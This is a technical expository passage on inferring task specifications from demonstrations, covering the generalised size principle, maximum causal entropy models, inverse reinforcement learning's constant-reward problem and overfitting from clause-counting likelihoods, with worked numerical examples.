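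Suppose one of the ten demonstrations fails both tasks, perhaps because the demonstrator never reaches the goal, and competence is 0.9. The nine successes favor the narrower task by a factor of $4^9$, or 262,144. The failure has a factor of 0.1/0.9375 under the narrower task and 0.1/0.75 under the wider one, a ratio of 0.8, which reduces the narrower task's lead to about 210,000 to 1.

The failure cut the lead to a fifth of what it was. Most of the loss comes from the missing success, which would have contributed another factor of 4. The rest comes from the size principle, which also applies to failures. A random actor fails the wider task less often, so the demonstrator's 10% chance of failing is spread over a smaller share of the possible traces, and each failing trace gets a higher probability.

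Under the original principle, both tasks would have a likelihood of zero after this failure. The difference is just as large when a demonstration satisfies one task but not the other. Suppose all ten demonstrations reach the goal but some go through the puddle, and competence is still 0.9 for both tasks.

| Dry demonstrations | Wet demonstrations | Likelier task | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Reach the goal and avoid the puddle | about 1.05 million to 1 |
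| 9 | 1 | Reach the goal and avoid the puddle | about 7,800 to 1 |
| 8 | 2 | Reach the goal and avoid the puddle | about 58 to 1 |
| 7 | 3 | Reach the goal | about 2.3 to 1 |

A single wet demonstration now looks like a slip, but after three the agent seems not to mind getting wet. An observer who assumes a more competent agent expects fewer mistakes, so they would give up on the narrower task after fewer wet demonstrations.

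### How far the behaviour departs from random

The likelihood has a more compact form, which uses a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between two coins, one that lands heads with probability $p$ and one with probability $q$, is:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$D(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when the coins are identical and positive otherwise. If somebody designs a code for recording tosses of the second coin and then uses it for the first, $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is how much longer the record will be per toss, on average, than it needed to be. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

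In the likelihood, "heads" means satisfying the task. Suppose the demonstrations are representative, in the sense that the share that succeed is about equal to the demonstrator's competence, so $k \approx n p_T$. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood for $n$ demonstrations and substituting this value gives $n$ times the divergence, plus a constant that is the same for all tasks. Therefore:

$$P(D \mid T) \propto \exp\big(n \, D(p_T \,\|\, q_T)\big) \quad \text{approximately}$$

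In the case with one failure, the divergence is 0.95 nats for the wider task and 2.18 for the narrower. The difference is about 1.225 nats per demonstration, or 12.25 nats over ten demonstrations, and the exponential of 12.25 is again about 210,000.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how the observer sets the competence. If the observer uses the share of demonstrations that satisfy the task, then $k = n p_T$ by construction and the two forms agree. If the observer assumes a competence of 0.9 and all ten demonstrations succeed, the compact form gives the lead for nine successes, which is a fifth of the correct lead.

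Vazquez-Chanlatte interprets the compact form as a measure of how unusual the demonstrations would be for a random actor. Sanov's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of unusual samples shrinks, implies that a random actor's chance of succeeding this often falls roughly as $\exp(-n\,D)$. This is exact when all ten demonstrations succeed. A random actor would have about a 1 in a million chance of reaching the goal all ten times, and about a 1 in a trillion chance of reaching it dry all ten times. The most likely task is the one at which a random actor would be least likely to succeed this often. This is the same "suspicious coincidence" as in the Dalmatians example, except that the comparison is with someone acting at random rather than someone pursuing the wider task.

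### Why the formula can't separate a task from its opposite

The divergence measures how far the demonstrator is from random but not in which direction, so it has the same value for a task and its negation, which is absurd. If the demonstrator satisfies a task with probability $p$ and a random actor satisfies it with probability $q$, they satisfy its negation with probabilities $1-p$ and $1-q$. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $q$ with $1-q$ only swaps the two terms of the divergence, so their sum stays the same.

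Suppose all ten demonstrations reach the goal. The divergence for "reach the goal" is $\ln(1/0.25)$, about 1.39 nats. For "never reach the goal", the random-success rate is 0.75 and the demonstrator's estimated competence is zero, so the divergence is also $\ln(1/0.25)$. The formula therefore gives the hypothesis that the person was trying to reach the goal the same support as the hypothesis that they tried ten times to avoid it and failed every time.

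This is why Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues require the demonstrator to be at least as good as random, and rule out any task with $p_T < q_T$. "Never reach the goal" is ruled out because its $p_T$ is zero and its $q_T$ is 0.75. In general, a demonstrator who does better than random at a task must do worse than random at its negation, so exactly one of the two remains. If $p_T = q_T$, both remain, but the divergence is zero and the demonstrations support neither.

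The problem arises because the observer estimates competence separately for each task, so the estimate can be zero. If the observer had assumed a competence of 0.9 for every task, ten visits to the goal would be about 366,000 times as likely under "reach the goal" as under random action, and about 9,500 times less likely under "never reach the goal" than under random action.

The requirement is sensible, but people can be worse than random at what they are trying to do. Someone who trusts a map that puts the goal to the west, when it is to the east, will reach it less often than someone wandering at random. Under this rule, the observer would have to conclude that the person with the map wasn't looking for the goal.

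### Recovering a rule on a grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on their grid of coloured tiles. They assumed that the robot already had the requirements to reach a charger and avoid lava but lacked the rule against charging while wet. A human operator gave five demonstrations to convey the missing rule.

The candidates came from a small grammar that combines the four tile colours with "not", "and" and "if … then", and with expressions for "always so far", "at least once" and "since". The researchers removed the formulas that nothing could satisfy and joined each of the remaining 930 to the requirements the robot already had. Some candidates were odd, such as a rule that the robot should be wet before it enters lava.

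Scoring a candidate requires its random-success rate, which can be hard to compute. The general problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, a task with no known efficient method. The researchers estimated the rate by simulating random actors and computed it exactly with binary decision diagrams, which compactly represent every possible course of events without listing them. Each computation took 0.4 seconds on average.

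They also found a way to skip most of the computations. If each task in a series contains the one before, and all of them accept the same demonstrations, then they have the same estimated competence. The random-success rate cannot fall as the tasks get wider, so the narrowest task has the highest likelihood. (The inequality in the paper's second lemma is reversed, but the proof beneath it is right.) The search therefore starts from the task that accepts nothing and moves outwards through wider ones, computing a random-success rate only when a task accepts more of the demonstrations than every task immediately inside it.

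The search took 95 seconds and used 172 of these computations, about 18% of the number of candidates. The selected formula was the missing rule: whenever the robot is on a charger and has been in the water at some point, it must not have touched water since it last visited a drying tile. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues could then combine this rule with the requirements the robot already had.

It is impressive that five demonstrations were enough to pick out one rule from 930 when all the candidates that passed the competence requirement had equal prior probability. But this was a single run on a single grid, so it doesn't show how often the method would choose the wrong rule. The set of candidates also made the problem easier than it might have been. A formula built from a few colours can't describe one particular path across the grid, so the grammar excluded the rule "exactly the traces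 shown" before the likelihood was applied.

### Measuring accidental success on real robots

Simulating random actors becomes impractical when a task is very narrow. If a random actor satisfies the task one time in a million, a thousand simulations will probably produce no successes, and an estimated rate of zero can't be used as a denominator. Random movement is also a strange baseline for a robot arm, because the arm could move randomly for years without setting down a mug.

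*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) breaks a closely related problem into steps. In the example, a person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. The method starts with a weak task, such as putting the mug down anywhere, samples ways of carrying it out, and estimates the fraction that also meet the next requirement. It then adds that requirement to the task and repeats the process. If one in a hundred plans for putting the mug down lands it on the coaster, and one in a hundred of those keeps it upright, then one plan in 10,000 meets both requirements. An observer can estimate each step's fraction with a few hundred or a few thousand samples, even if the first batch contains no plan that meets every requirement.

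The baseline here is instead someone competently doing something less specific, which is closer to how Tenenbaum compared powers of two with even numbers. This is arguably a better comparison for everyday tasks, because an observer usually wants to know whether a particular feature of what a person did was intentional, rather than whether the person was moving at random.

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) first finds the formulas about object placement that hold in every demonstration. It then uses a separate set of arrangements, generated without the person's rules, to calculate the probability that a demonstration would satisfy each formula "without intent". A pattern that appears in most of these arrangements is poor evidence of a rule, even if it holds in every demonstration. The method needs no model of how the world responds to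 actions because it works from a set of examples, but its results depend on how those examples were generated.

### The conditions on the generalised principle

The derivation above rests on an unstated assumption about time. It sums the probabilities of complete traces, which include the outcomes of chance events, so the constraint on success applies to actions and chance events together. The model's demonstrator can therefore count as successful because chance events were favorable.

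In the one-move world, the wind comes equally often whatever the actor does, so nobody can succeed at "don't get blown down" with probability above 31/32. The formula still allows an observer to set competence at that task to 1. It then assigns probability zero to every trace in which the wind blows, as if the actor could foresee a gust and avoid it.

In Section 4.4 of the dissertation, Vazquez-Chanlatte accordingly limits the result to a special case, in which a fixed sequence of actions leads to the same sequence of states with high probability. The formal condition is that the uncertainty about the demonstrator's actions is nearly the same whether one considers only the states revealed so far or all the states, including future ones. This holds if the world is deterministic, and more generally if the demonstrator's choices don't typically depend on chance outcomes.

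The result is narrower than the dissertation's introduction suggests by calling it a generalisation of the size principle to stochastic dynamics. The formula handles a demonstrator who fails and traces that are unequally likely under random action. It also gives sensible answers about chance events that the demonstrator ignores. But it isn't reliable when a demonstrator reacts to bad luck, as the agent did when the wind pushed it into the water and it went to dry off. For such cases, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces the model with one whose demonstrator can respond to chance events only after they have happened.

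## When does the likelihood favour a task that accepts too much?

The generalised size principle usually works against a task that accepts too much, because a random actor satisfies such a task easily. This depends on the likelihood measuring how probable each demonstration was. Some observers use a simpler score, such as whether the demonstrations fit the task or whether the behaviour was optimal, and the task that accepts every trace is then always among the best-scoring. Failures and gambles by the demonstrator can also favour a wider task, even when the observer fully models the demonstrator.

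### Scoring only whether the demonstrations fit

Suppose an observer gives each demonstration a score of 0.9 if a candidate task accepts it and 0.1 if the task rejects it, so that one mistake doesn't eliminate the task. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$, which is below one half, and the task accepts $k$ of the $n$ demonstrations, the total score is:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{k}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-k}$$

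Adding traces to a task never lowers its score, because the task still fits every demonstration it fit before and may fit more. The task that accepts every trace fits all $n$ demonstrations, so no other task can score higher.

In the small world of 256 traces, ten dry visits to the goal give the same score to "reach the goal and avoid the puddle", "reach the goal" and "do anything at all". If one of the ten visits goes through the puddle, the two wider tasks lead the narrowest by 9 to 1. With the same demonstrations and a competence of 0.9, the generalised size principle favoured the narrowest task over "reach the goal" by about 7,800 to 1. (All the figures for invented cases here come from applying the formulas, not from published experiments.)

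The score is a correct likelihood for a different kind of evidence, which comes from weak sampling. Somebody picks traces without regard to the task, and a judge labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. If the judge gets one label in ten wrong and has labelled every trace acceptable so far, the formula gives the probability of those labels. The tie is then justified, because the labels contain no evidence against the wider tasks.

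Using the same score for demonstrations is a mistake, because the demonstrator chose the traces with the task in mind. The scores aren't probabilities of traces, since their sum over all 256 traces isn't one. It is 38.4 for the puddle task, 76.8 for "reach the goal" and 230.4 for the task that accepts everything. Dividing each score by its task's total turns the scores into probabilities. A dry demonstration is then twice as likely under the puddle task as under "reach the goal", and six times as likely as under the task that accepts everything. After ten dry demonstrations, the likelihood favours the puddle task over "reach the goal" by 1,024 to 1. This is a weaker version of the size principle, with a factor of 2 per demonstration instead of 4, because the 240 traces that the puddle task rejects still contribute most of its total.

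Rejected examples would also break the tie, without any change to the formula. If the judge labels a trace through the puddle unacceptable, the puddle task scores 0.9 for matching that label and both wider tasks score 0.1.

With neither correction, a preference for short descriptions makes the problem worse. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) surveys ways to learn formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for describing how events unfold over time. It notes that the smallest formula consistent with a set of positive examples is "true", which every sequence satisfies. Roy and colleagues avoid this by requiring formulas, like automata, to be both concise and specific. "True" fails this requirement whenever a more specific formula of the permitted size fits the examples, because every formula implies "true".

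### Scoring only whether the behaviour was optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning has had a similar problem from the beginning. In its simplest form, a reward explains someone's behaviour if no other way of acting would have earned more on average. A reward that is the same whatever happens therefore explains any behaviour, because every way of acting earns the same amount.

Rudolf Kalman formulated a version of the inverse problem for control systems in 1964, according to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which gives the reward that is always zero as the most trivial example of the problem's ambiguity. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the whole set of rewards for which a given way of acting is optimal. They then treated choosing a reward from this set as an optimisation problem, as The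 Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that no single experiment can establish that an agent's reward isn't constant, since an indifferent agent can do anything, including exactly what an agent with a goal would do.

We can treat a task as a reward of 1 for an accepted trace and 0 for a rejected one. The reward is then constant for two tasks, the one that accepts every trace and the one that accepts none, so all behaviour is optimal for both. The second is an odd explanation of the demonstrations, since it means that the demonstrator was attempting the impossible.

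In a deterministic world, scoring optimality is otherwise the same as scoring fit, because any accepted trace earns the maximum. The two can differ when outcomes are random. Suppose going left satisfies a task 50% of the time and going right satisfies it 40% of the time, so going left is optimal. A wider task might also accept most of what happens on the right, making going left the worse choice. Widening a task can therefore lower its optimality score, but a constant reward always gets the best possible score.

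Adding demonstrators doesn't rule out the constant reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour. The researchers keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set, but the constant reward always stays in it because no demonstrator falls short under that reward.

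Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the surviving rewards come close to those that make an ideal demonstrator optimal. This doesn't rule out the constant reward, which also makes the ideal demonstrator optimal. One of their remedies is to compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy known to be worse. A constant reward can't explain the difference, because it assigns both the same value.

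Mistakes in the demonstrations can rule out even more of the alternatives to a constant reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that real demonstrations may not be perfectly optimal for any non-trivial reward. An observer who insists on optimality would then have only trivial explanations left. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, met a related difficulty when they generated five imperfect attempts to hover a simulated helicopter and used them to train controllers. A method that looked for costs under which the demonstrations were optimal produced a poor controller, because no such costs could reproduce the features of the imperfect flights.

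An observer who knows only that somebody acted optimally can conclude that the person might have been indifferent, but not that an indifferent person would probably have acted that way. Optimality determines which actions are permissible but not how often someone would take each one. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out, an agent with zero reward could act at random or repeat a single action forever, and both would be optimal.

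Adding a model of how the agent chooses corrects this. Under maximum entropy, an agent with a constant reward acts at random, so it would have about a 1 in a trillion chance of reaching the goal dry ten times in a row. The demonstrations are therefore strong evidence against a constant reward.

Excluding the constant reward still doesn't leave a single answer. A numerical example in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) starts with complete knowledge of how an agent whose choices are partly random behaves. The inferred reward reproduces this behaviour closely but differs from the true reward. Behaviour under two different discount factors, which determine how much less a later reward is worth than an earlier one, can identify the reward up to a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes exactly what each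 kind of data leaves undetermined, rather than adding assumptions until one reward remains. Researchers can then combine sources that complement each other.

### A wider task can absorb a failure

The generalised size principle avoids both problems, but when the demonstrator fails it can still favour a task that accepts too much. Suppose someone is trying to stop a toy car inside a marked square, which a random actor would manage 40% of the time. The person succeeds in nine of ten attempts, and in the other the car stops just over the line. A wider task also accepts a strip around the square. A random actor would satisfy that task 50% of the time, and all ten demonstrations satisfy it.

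If the observer sets competence to the observed success rate, it is 0.9 for the true task and 1 for the wider one. Compared with their probability under random action, the ten demonstrations have these likelihoods:

$$\text{true task: } \left(\frac{0.9}{0.4}\right)^{9} \times \frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 246 \qquad\qquad \text{wider task: } \left(\frac{1}{0.5}\right)^{10} = 1{,}024$$

The likelihood favours the wider task by about 4.2 to 1. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proved that the narrowest task in a nested series has the highest likelihood when all the tasks accept the same demonstrations. Their result doesn't apply here because the wider task accepts one more demonstration.

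This doesn't lead the observer to infer a task that accepts everything, which would have a likelihood of 1 on the same scale, far below the true task's 246. A wider task that accepts the failure beats the true one only if its random-success rate is below about 0.58. This is why one wet demonstration in the small world didn't favour "reach the goal". A random actor satisfies that task four times as often as the puddle task, which lowers its likelihood more than explaining one slip raises it.

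Part of the wider task's lead comes from the estimate of competence, because counting the failure as a success makes the demonstrator look perfect. If the observer assumes a competence of 0.9 for both tasks, the lead falls to about 1.4 to 1. At 0.8, the true task leads by about 1.6 to 1, because an observer who expects mistakes has less reason to reinterpret this one as a success. The two tasks tie at about 0.86.

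A learner can reasonably take the failure as some evidence for the wider task. In the model, a demonstrator's misses are distributed like a random actor's, so only one in six should land in the strip. If later misses follow this pattern, five in six will fall outside both tasks, and the true task will gain about 0.14 nats per demonstration on average and eventually overtake the wider task.

But people's mistakes are often near misses. If all of this person's misses land in the strip, the wider task gains about 0.14 nats per demonstration. After 100 demonstrations with ten misses, the likelihood ratio favours it by about 1.5 million to 1. More data of this kind makes the error worse, because the model's assumption about how people fail is wrong.

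A better model of failure would correct this. If the observer expected every miss to land in the strip, a miss would be as likely under the true task as under random action, because the demonstrator fails 10% of the time and a random actor stops in the strip 10% of the time. The true task's likelihood would then rise to about 1,478, which is about 1.4 times the wider task's. But the observer needs some reason to expect near misses. Otherwise, any demonstration that satisfied a wider task could count as a failed attempt at a narrower one.

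### An agent who can't foresee luck

The toy-car example used the plain maximum entropy formula, in which the demonstrator seems to foresee chance events. Ziebart and colleagues designed the *principle of maximum causal entropy* for agents who see how the world responds only after they act. *Causal entropy* is the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far, summed over the episode. The principle selects the way of acting that has the highest causal entropy among those that meet the known constraints, such as how often the agent succeeds.

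Ziebart and colleagues justify this choice with a guarantee about prediction. Suppose a forecaster predicts each action from the events before it and receives a larger penalty the lower the probability it assigned to the actual action. The maximum causal entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case penalty among forecasts that use the same information.

Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the ordinary entropy of complete traces favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, because this entropy adds the uncertainty of the world's responses to the uncertainty of the agent's actions. For example, if a safe action has one outcome and a risky one has two equally likely outcomes, an agent with no goal would take the risk two times in three. The generalised size principle avoids this bias because its formula starts from the behaviour of a random actor, but the formula still lets the agent's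 desire to succeed affect chance events. In a deterministic world, the world's responses add no uncertainty, so the two principles agree.

To calculate the agent's behaviour, we work backwards from the end of the episode. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, $a$ an action, and $h'$ the history after the world responds. The *soft Bellman equations* are:

$$V(h) = \begin{cases} \lambda\,T(h) & \text{if the episode is over} \\ \ln \sum_a e^{Q(h,a)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(h') \mid h, a\big]$$

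$T(h)$ is 1 if the task accepts the finished trace and 0 if it doesn't. $Q(h,a)$, the value of an action, is the average value of the situations it might lead to, weighted by their real probabilities. $V(h)$ combines the values of all the available actions. The ordinary Bellman equation would take only the largest of these, as if the agent always chose the best action. The soft version allows for worse choices, and the agent takes each action with probability:

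$$\pi(a \mid h) = e^{Q(h,a) - V(h)}$$

$\lambda$ is the agent's *rationality*. At zero the agent acts at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Its success rate rises with $\lambda$, so an observer can find the value that gives a particular success rate by bisection. Here $\lambda$ affects only the agent's choices, whereas in the earlier formula a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ increased the weight of every successful trace, including those that succeeded by luck.

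The equations use whole histories because a task may depend on something that happened much earlier, such as the agent getting wet, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia make the calculation manageable by storing it as a binary decision diagram, which merges equivalent situations and skips choices that make no difference. They show that the diagram grows at most linearly with the length of the episode.

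The causal model handles bad luck much better than the plain maximum entropy model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia open with an agent that tries to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones but fails because the wind pushes it off course. They assume a competence of 0.9 and compare the true task with two of its parts and with the task that accepts everything. Under the causal model, the true task is more than three times as likely as any of the others. Under the plain model, it is the least likely of the four, and the task that accepts everything is the most likely. The plain formula uses only the fact that the attempt failed, whereas the causal model scores each action by what it was likely to achieve when the agent took it.

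In the plain model, the paper gives the true task a log likelihood of −3.17 relative to random action. This is probably a base-2 logarithm, because the formula can't produce a natural logarithm that low at this competence. If so, the failed trace was about a ninth as likely under the true task as under random action.

### A gamble that pays off

The causal model can also favour a wider task after a *success*. Suppose someone has to cross a stream, either by a bridge, which always keeps people dry, or by stepping stones, which keep them dry half the time. The narrow task is to cross and stay dry. The wide task is to cross, wet or dry, which both routes always achieve. The person uses the stones and stays dry, so the demonstration satisfies both tasks.

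With a rationality of 4, the bridge has a value of 4 under the narrow task and the stones have a value of 2, since they succeed half the time. The agent uses the stones with probability $e^2/(e^4+e^2)$, or about 12%. Under the wide task, both routes have a value of 4, so the agent uses the stones half the time. The chance of staying dry on the stones is one half under both tasks, so it cancels in the likelihood ratio. The demonstration is therefore about 4.2 times as likely under the wide task as under the narrow one.

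The plain formula gives the opposite result. It starts from a random actor, who uses the bridge half the time, crosses dry on the stones a quarter of the time and falls in a quarter of the time. Under the narrow task, it multiplies the first two of these probabilities by $e^4$, about 54.6, and then rescales all three to add up to one. The dry crossing on the stones then has a probability of about 33%, against 25% under the wide task, so the likelihood favours the narrow task by about 1.3 to 1.

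Two further tasks help to show what each model is doing:

| Task | Random-success rate | Probability of the demonstration, causal model | Probability of the demonstration, plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross and stay dry | 75% | 6.0% | 33.1% |
| Cross, wet or dry | 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Cross by the stones, wet or dry | 50% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Cross by the stones and stay dry | 25% | 44.0% | 94.8% |

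The last figure in the plain column is impossible. Anyone who uses the stones has a 50% chance of falling in, so nobody could produce this demonstration with a probability above 50%. The plain model's demonstrator acts as if they knew in advance that they wouldn't fall in.

The causal model gives its highest likelihood to using the stones, wet or dry. This task is narrower than staying dry by either route, at least by random-success rate, so the model gives higher likelihood to tasks that make the person's choice sensible, not simply to wider ones. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derive two rules of thumb for changing a task so that it explains a demonstration better. One is to lower the value of the actions the agent didn't take, which here means rejecting the bridge. The other is to raise the value of the possible outcomes of the action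 it did take, so that the action looks less risky, which here means accepting a wet crossing. The second rule widens the task even though every demonstration already fits.

This inference is sound if the person knew the risks and could easily have used the bridge, since someone who badly wanted to stay dry would probably have used it. Whether the person then fell in is irrelevant, and it makes no difference in the causal model, which favours the wide task by 4.2 to 1 either way. The plain model favours the narrow task by 1.3 to 1 when the person stays dry, but would favour the wide task by about 41 to 1 if the person had fallen in.

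The inference goes wrong if the person didn't see the bridge, overestimated their balance or thought the bridge was too far away. The observer would have to model what the person believed or include the effort of each route. More demonstrations would also help if the person usually takes the bridge. Each bridge crossing is about 1.8 times as likely under the narrow task, so three of them would outweigh one gamble.

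The result also depends heavily on the assumed rationality. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues set it to 10 in their experiments with that method because they had only one or two demonstrations. At that value, a single trip across the stones would favour the wide task by about 75 to 1. Setting competence to the observed success rate would be worse. After one dry crossing, the estimate would be 1, and the narrow task would have a likelihood of zero because only the bridge guarantees staying dry.

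### Causal entropy on the coloured grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the causal model on a grid where the agent slips left one time in 32. The task was again to charge, avoid lava and, if wet, dry off before charging, but now within ten steps. The observer received six unlabelled demonstrations. Five satisfied the task, and the sixth failed because the agent kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time.

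The researchers compared the full task with every combination of its three rules. For each candidate task, they set the agent's competence to the share of demonstrations that satisfied it. Each score below is the natural logarithm of a candidate's likelihood relative to the task that accepts everything.

| Task | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Recharge, avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 27 |
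| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| Accept everything | 0 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |

The full task was the most likely despite the unlabelled failure, about 160,000 times as likely as the next candidate. This is encouraging, but the researchers tried only eight candidates on one grid, and they made seven of them by removing rules from the true task. None was narrower than the true task or included an irrelevant condition.

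The three negative scores mean that three genuine parts of the task each had a lower likelihood than a task that accepts everything. The plain model couldn't have produced these scores. When competence equals the observed success rate, its log likelihood relative to random action is the number of demonstrations times a divergence, which is never negative. The causal model's score can be negative because it also depends on whether the agent's choices made sense. The stepping-stone effect could explain the low score for "avoid lava", if the agent walked past places where a slip would have sent it into the lava. An agent that cared only about avoiding lava would have stayed well away from those places, but one that also wanted to reach the charger might have accepted the risk.

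Rules that are correct together can therefore look wrong separately. If an observer had started from the task that accepts everything and added one rule at a time, keeping only those that raised the likelihood, "recharge" would have had to come first. The drying rule would then have raised the score from 5 to 15, and "avoid lava" would have raised it to 27 only after that.

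## When does the likelihood favour a task whose description is too long?

Under the size principle, a narrower task has a higher likelihood as long as it still fits the demonstrations. If the observer considers every possible task, the one with the highest likelihood is "exactly the traces shown", a rule that nobody can write down without copying out the demonstrations. Researchers usually exclude that rule from the start. But a milder form of the error can occur when they build tasks from separate conditions, because adding an unnecessary condition that happens to fit the demonstrations also raises the likelihood.

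### Memorising the demonstrations

After three distinct dry demonstrations in the small world, the list of exactly those traces leads the 16-trace puddle task by $(16/3)^3$, or about 152 to 1. More demonstrations are slow to cure this:

| Distinct dry demonstrations | Lead of the list over the puddle task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 152 to 1 |
| 6 | 360 to 1 |
| 10 | 110 to 1 |
| 16 | 1 to 1 |

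The list's lead in likelihood eventually shrinks as the list comes to include more of the true task's 16 traces. A demonstrator who picks from those traces at random needs about 54 demonstrations, on average, to show them all. Until all 16 have appeared, an observer who goes by likelihood alone prefers the list.

This is overfitting even though the list's extension is as small as possible. After three demonstrations, the next random one has an 81% chance of contradicting the list. If it does, the observer has to write a longer list, which the following demonstration would probably contradict too.

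Any three distinct dry demonstrations will match one of the 560 lists of three traces that can be chosen from the 16. A lead of 152 to 1 would therefore be impressive only if somebody had written down the matching list beforehand. Suppose the observer gives the puddle task some prior probability and divides the same amount equally among the 560 lists. Each list then has 1/560 of the puddle task's prior probability, so the puddle task is still ahead by about 3.7 to 1 after the demonstrations. A prior on description length applies this kind of correction systematically.

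Allowing for failure doesn't prevent overfitting. Suppose the demonstrator gives ten distinct demonstrations, nine dry and one through the puddle, and the observer sets competence to the observed success rate. The task that lists all ten demonstrations is then about 43,000 times as likely as the puddle task, so the observer memorises the mistake along with the successes.

Most methods, like the grammar on the coloured grid, do not allow such a list, but they can still add conditions that nobody intended.

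### Tasks built from clauses

The dinner-table study is a good example. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, describe a task as a set of clauses joined by "and". They write the clauses in linear temporal logic and allow three forms:

- An *always* clause requires something to be true at every step, such as keeping one's wrists away from the centrepiece.
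- An *eventually* clause requires something to happen at some step, such as putting the bowl in its place.
- A *before* clause forbids one thing until another has happened, such as placing the bowl before the small plate is down.

The last two forms can be conditional, since some meals don't need a bowl. The observer knows every possible clause and infers the task by deciding which ones to include. The true rule for the table has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces, and three for the order of the large plate, small plate and bowl.

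The researchers also built the prior clause by clause, including each always or eventually clause with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The prior odds of including a clause are therefore 4 to 1, so here the prior itself favours longer formulas.

They tried three priors for the order of the subtasks. The *sequence* prior puts all the subtasks in a single order, with every order equally probable. The *chains* prior shuffles the subtasks and then cuts the sequence into separate chains, with a 30% chance of a cut after each subtask. The *trees* prior arranges the subtasks in trees, where each subtask must precede everything below it. New subtasks are more likely to join large trees than small ones, which biases the prior towards long chains.

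A formula with $N$ clauses has $2^N$ possible combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes every clause true. Shah and colleagues assume no knowledge of the demonstrator or the world, so they treat the combinations as equally probable. They give a demonstration that satisfies the formula a likelihood proportional to $2^N$, and one that breaks it a small fixed value. Adding a clause that the demonstration also satisfies therefore doubles its likelihood. In terms of the generalised size principle, they assume a random-success rate of $2^{-N}$.

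Shah and colleagues' poster for the paper summarises the size principle as "Large likelihood for complex formula". This confuses the length of a formula with its extension, the set of possibilities that satisfy it. Counting clauses gives the right likelihood if every clause rules out half of the possibilities the others leave, but *before* clauses don't behave this way. If the large plate must precede the small plate and the small plate must precede the bowl, a third clause requiring the large plate to precede the bowl excludes nothing, yet counting it still doubles the likelihood.

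The error grows quickly as chains get longer. Three pieces in a fixed order have three *before* clauses, which contribute a factor of 8, while a random order would be correct one time in six. Eight pieces have 28 clauses, which contribute a factor of about 268 million, while a random order would be correct one time in 40,320. The clause count then overstates the evidence for the full sequence by a factor of about 6,700 per demonstration. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) nevertheless reuses the count as an approximation that satisfies the size principle.

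### Where counting clauses helped

In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the likelihood that counts clauses recovered the complete task better than the one that ignores their number. The posterior also concentrated on fewer formulas as demonstrations were added, but only with the likelihood that counts clauses.

The prior explains much of this. The true task had five threats to avoid and four points to visit, which makes nine "always" and "eventually" clauses. If the likelihood ignores complexity, a demonstration that satisfies a clause leaves that clause's probability at 0.8. The probability that all nine are in the formula therefore stays at $0.8^9$, or 13%, however many successful demonstrations there are. If each demonstration instead doubles the odds of every clause, five demonstrations raise those odds from 4 to 1 to 128 to 1, and the probability of having all nine rises to about 93%.

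The longer formula was correct here because the agents were following all nine clauses, but the same arithmetic applies to clauses they weren't following.

### What a needless clause gains

Suppose a clause has prior probability $p$, nobody intended it, and all $n$ demonstrations happen to satisfy it. Its odds rise by a factor of $2^n$. After five demonstrations, the observer considers it more probable than not if:

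$$32 \times \frac{p}{1-p} > 1, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{1}{33}$$

In general the threshold is $1/(2^n+1)$.

| Demonstrations, all satisfying the clause | Factor gained | Observer keeps the clause unless its prior probability is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/33 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/1,025 |

At the paper's setting of 0.8, a task description with a needless "always" or "eventually" clause is more probable than the same description without it, even before any demonstrations. Five demonstrations raise its probability to 99.2%.

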